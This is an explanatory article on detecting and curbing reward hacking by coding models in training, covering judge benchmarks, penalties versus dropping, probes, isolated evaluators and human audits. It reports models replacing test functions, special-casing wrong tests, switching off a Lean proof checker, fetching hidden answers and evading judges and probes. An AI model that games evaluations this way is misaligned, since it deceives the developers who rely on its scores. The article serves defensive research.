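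The TRACE benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), contains 517 coding sessions, 249 of them honest. A model wrote the sessions, and software engineers checked them. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it saw ten together. Each score is the average of the F1 for hacks and the F1 for honest sessions, and a coin toss would score about 50%. The scores are often misread as the share of hacks caught.

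Seeing sessions together probably helps because the judge can compare unusual behavior with normal behavior. Reinforcement learning already produces groups of attempts at the same task, so a developer could show the judge a whole group with little extra effort. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer judges may do better on TRACE, but the much newer models tested in HackBench still missed many hacks.

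Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges often missed hacks because the user in the session had accepted the result or because the agent had openly described what it was doing. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges can also give too much weight to an agent's stated reasoning.

### Drop flagged attempts or penalize them?

In imitation training, a developer who finds a hack can only remove or mask it, but in reinforcement learning the developer can drop a flagged attempt from the update or penalize it with a low reward.

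*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* tests the small model Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that lets the model replace the function that runs the tests with its own. The model used the loophole in about 0.1% of its answers before training and about 79% after 200 training steps without any protection.

In the project's first experiments, with three runs per method, hacking stayed near zero when the developers penalized attempts flagged by a detector that was always right. When they dropped the flagged attempts instead, hacking reached 0.9%. The remaining hacks arose because some answers solved the problem and also replaced the test function. The detector did not count these answers as hacks, so the model still earned rewards for replacing the function.

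When the detector was imperfect, dropping flagged attempts prevented hacking less reliably than penalizing them. Penalties based on a model judge that was right only about half the time during training still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used the same judge to drop attempts ended in widespread hacking. When a detector drops most of a batch, the few hacks it missed make up a larger share of what remains. However, penalties also punish honest answers that the detector flags by mistake. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with dropping solved about 2 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties.

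A penalty can also be too small. In these experiments, a correct answer earned 3 points and correct formatting another 0.5. A flagged hack lost the 3 points, while an undetected one kept them. If the detector catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest wrong answer earns 0.5. If the model's chance of solving the problem is $s$, an honest attempt earns $0.5 + 3s$ on average, ignoring false alarms. Hacking earns 0.8 on average, so it is the better choice when $s$ is below 10%. Lowering the reward for a flagged hack to −0.5 reduces hacking's average reward to −0.1 and removes the incentive, but every false alarm then takes 4 points from a correct honest answer.

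The same arithmetic may explain why easier problems reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B ten times on hard problems without a detector, and it learned to hack in every run. On an easier set, it did so in six of ten runs.

### Real detectors do worse than their accuracy suggests

Wong and colleagues ran the coding experiment with ten runs per method and twice as many training steps. They used two kinds of detector, a language model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They penalized flagged attempts, but the model still learned to hack in most runs.

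They then simulated detectors by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time protected against hacks as well as or better than real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. As in the earlier experiments with test errors, systematic mistakes did more harm than random ones, because the model can learn which hacks a real detector tends to miss.

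A probe had worked much better in the first project, where no penalized run ended in hacking. That probe was trained on examples of the same loophole, while the newer study's standard probe was trained on other data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the loophole, that probe also suppressed the hacking. Developers can therefore protect fairly well against a known hack, but a filter must also handle hacks nobody has seen yet.

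In the newer study, neither dropping flagged attempts nor penalizing them was clearly better. Dropping removed the model's incentive to change its activations in ways that mislead the probe, but the model still found hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Dropping brought no benefit with judges. Stronger penalties suppressed hacking better, but in the harshest setting 40% of the runs collapsed and the model returned only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues recommend dropping attempts flagged by a probe, using a capable judge, and setting either detector to flag generously. None of their methods removed hacking completely without some loss of performance.

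### When every kept answer is honest

Dropping hacks and penalizing them both depend on catching them. A 2025 experiment tested what a model learns when every answer in its training set is honest.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems along with their tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. When they told the model to make sure it passed the tests, even if that took a special case, it hacked 28% of the time.

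The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, used a model judge to select honest ones, and checked the selection by hand, which caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. The final set had 146 answers with their reasoning. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on this set, with the instruction to pass the tests deleted.

After fine-tuning, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in the training data, hacking fell, as expected from training on honest answers.

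They attribute this to the student learning from the reasoning as well as the answers. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests before deciding to write the correct solution first. Such thoughts are a response to the instruction in the prompt, so when the instruction is removed, the student learns to have them unprompted and sometimes acts on them.

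Readers objected that the result is less surprising if the kept reasoning was already suspect. The researchers replied that most of it wasn't: in a random sample of ten texts, two were as suspicious as their worst examples, one was borderline and seven looked innocent. Another reader suggested that the filter might have kept mainly problems where hacking is difficult, so the model talked about hacking without doing it. The researchers answered that with ten attempts per problem, they could often find an honest answer even where hacks were common.

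These replies show that a minority of the data contained openly suspicious reasoning, but they don't show that the rest of the data caused the effect. A third of the texts stated an intention to pass the tests, which is a large share. The obvious experiment is to delete the reasoning and train on the answers alone. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it.

They also trained other models on the same data to test whether the answers carried a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini, which wrote them, could pick up. Hacking rose in GPT-4o. It fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, but both still hacked more than when they were trained on data that kept the instruction. A signal specific to GPT-4o-mini therefore can't be the whole explanation.

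The researchers don't think this mechanism causes the reward hacking in today's leading models, but it matters to anyone who gives a teacher extra instructions and removes them before training. A filter that checks only the final answer would pass all 146 sessions, but the student also imitates every word of the reasoning. Leaving the instruction in the record is an easy precaution, and it reversed the effect here.

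### Putting the evaluator out of reach

Many hacks are possible only because the agent can read or change something that belongs to the evaluator. A developer can prevent many of these by running the evaluator in a separate environment and passing it only the finished work. Zheng and colleagues estimated that this would have blocked the known hacks in 82% to 95% of the tasks in each of four groups: tasks where agents had read hidden files, altered trusted files, passed unauthorized material to the evaluator, or tampered with the source of the score.

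The estimate assumes that an agent blocked from one route won't find another, so the real benefit may be smaller. But the measure needs no model calls and works the same way on every session, so it is a better first step than a judge.

Running the evaluator in a separate environment can't repair a weak check. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a program checks each proof. The evaluator ran separately and rebuilt the whole project, but the agent's submission contained a setting that switched off an essential part of the proof checker, so the false proof received full marks. Another agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and submitted them in the right format. Separation also didn't protect evaluators that treat a crash or a missing result as a pass.

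In Countdown-Code, protecting the test file would have stopped the model from rewriting the test. The model could still have changed the target in the file it was supposed to edit, so the evaluator also needs its own copy of the problem.

### A separate evaluator for the final test

If the agent learns to exploit the evaluator used in training, its scores from that evaluator will keep improving, but a separate evaluator can reveal the problem. In another of their projects, Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent design benchmarks and revise them until two solver models did badly. The agent could have found questions that were hard only for those two models, so the researchers also tested a model whose results the agent never saw. On one benchmark, the two solvers scored 43.5 and 51.2 out of 100 and the outside model scored 39.1, so the benchmark was hard for that model too.

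The final evaluator has to be substantially different from the one used in training. When Qwen3-4B learned to produce hacks that one judge accepted, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Wong and colleagues then gave the same answers to three other judges that had not been used in training, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. A second language model may share most of the first one's blind spots, so hidden tests or human reviewers are a more independent check.

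A separate evaluator also loses its independence if developers repeatedly use it to choose between training runs, because its errors begin to influence which model they keep.

### Human audits of accepted sessions

Human reviewers can look for hacks that no rule or judge anticipates. They should sample from the accepted sessions, since the student model trains on those. If a share $h$ of accepted sessions are hacks, a random sample of $n$ contains at least one hack with probability $1-(1-h)^n$.

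| Share of hacks | 50 sessions | 100 sessions | 250 sessions | 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1.2% | 45% | 70% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 63% |

The middle row uses the share of hacks in Countdown-Code, which was enough to make a model cheat on almost every problem. At that share, an audit of 100 sessions would have contained no hacks 30% of the time. The table also assumes reviewers recognize every hack they see. If they recognize half, auditing 250 sessions gives a 78% chance of finding one.

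Developers can't realistically read 250 sessions of a million characters each, so those with long sessions need to choose which ones to read. Sessions that pass a task the teacher almost never solves are good candidates, as are those where the tests and a judge disagree. Developers can't estimate how common hacks are from a targeted sample, so it makes sense to review a small random sample as well.

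Reviewers also need more than the session. BenchShield's annotators used the evaluator's code, the score records and the environment's configuration to settle their labels. A developer who deletes these after training cannot repeat the audit when someone discovers a new kind of hack.
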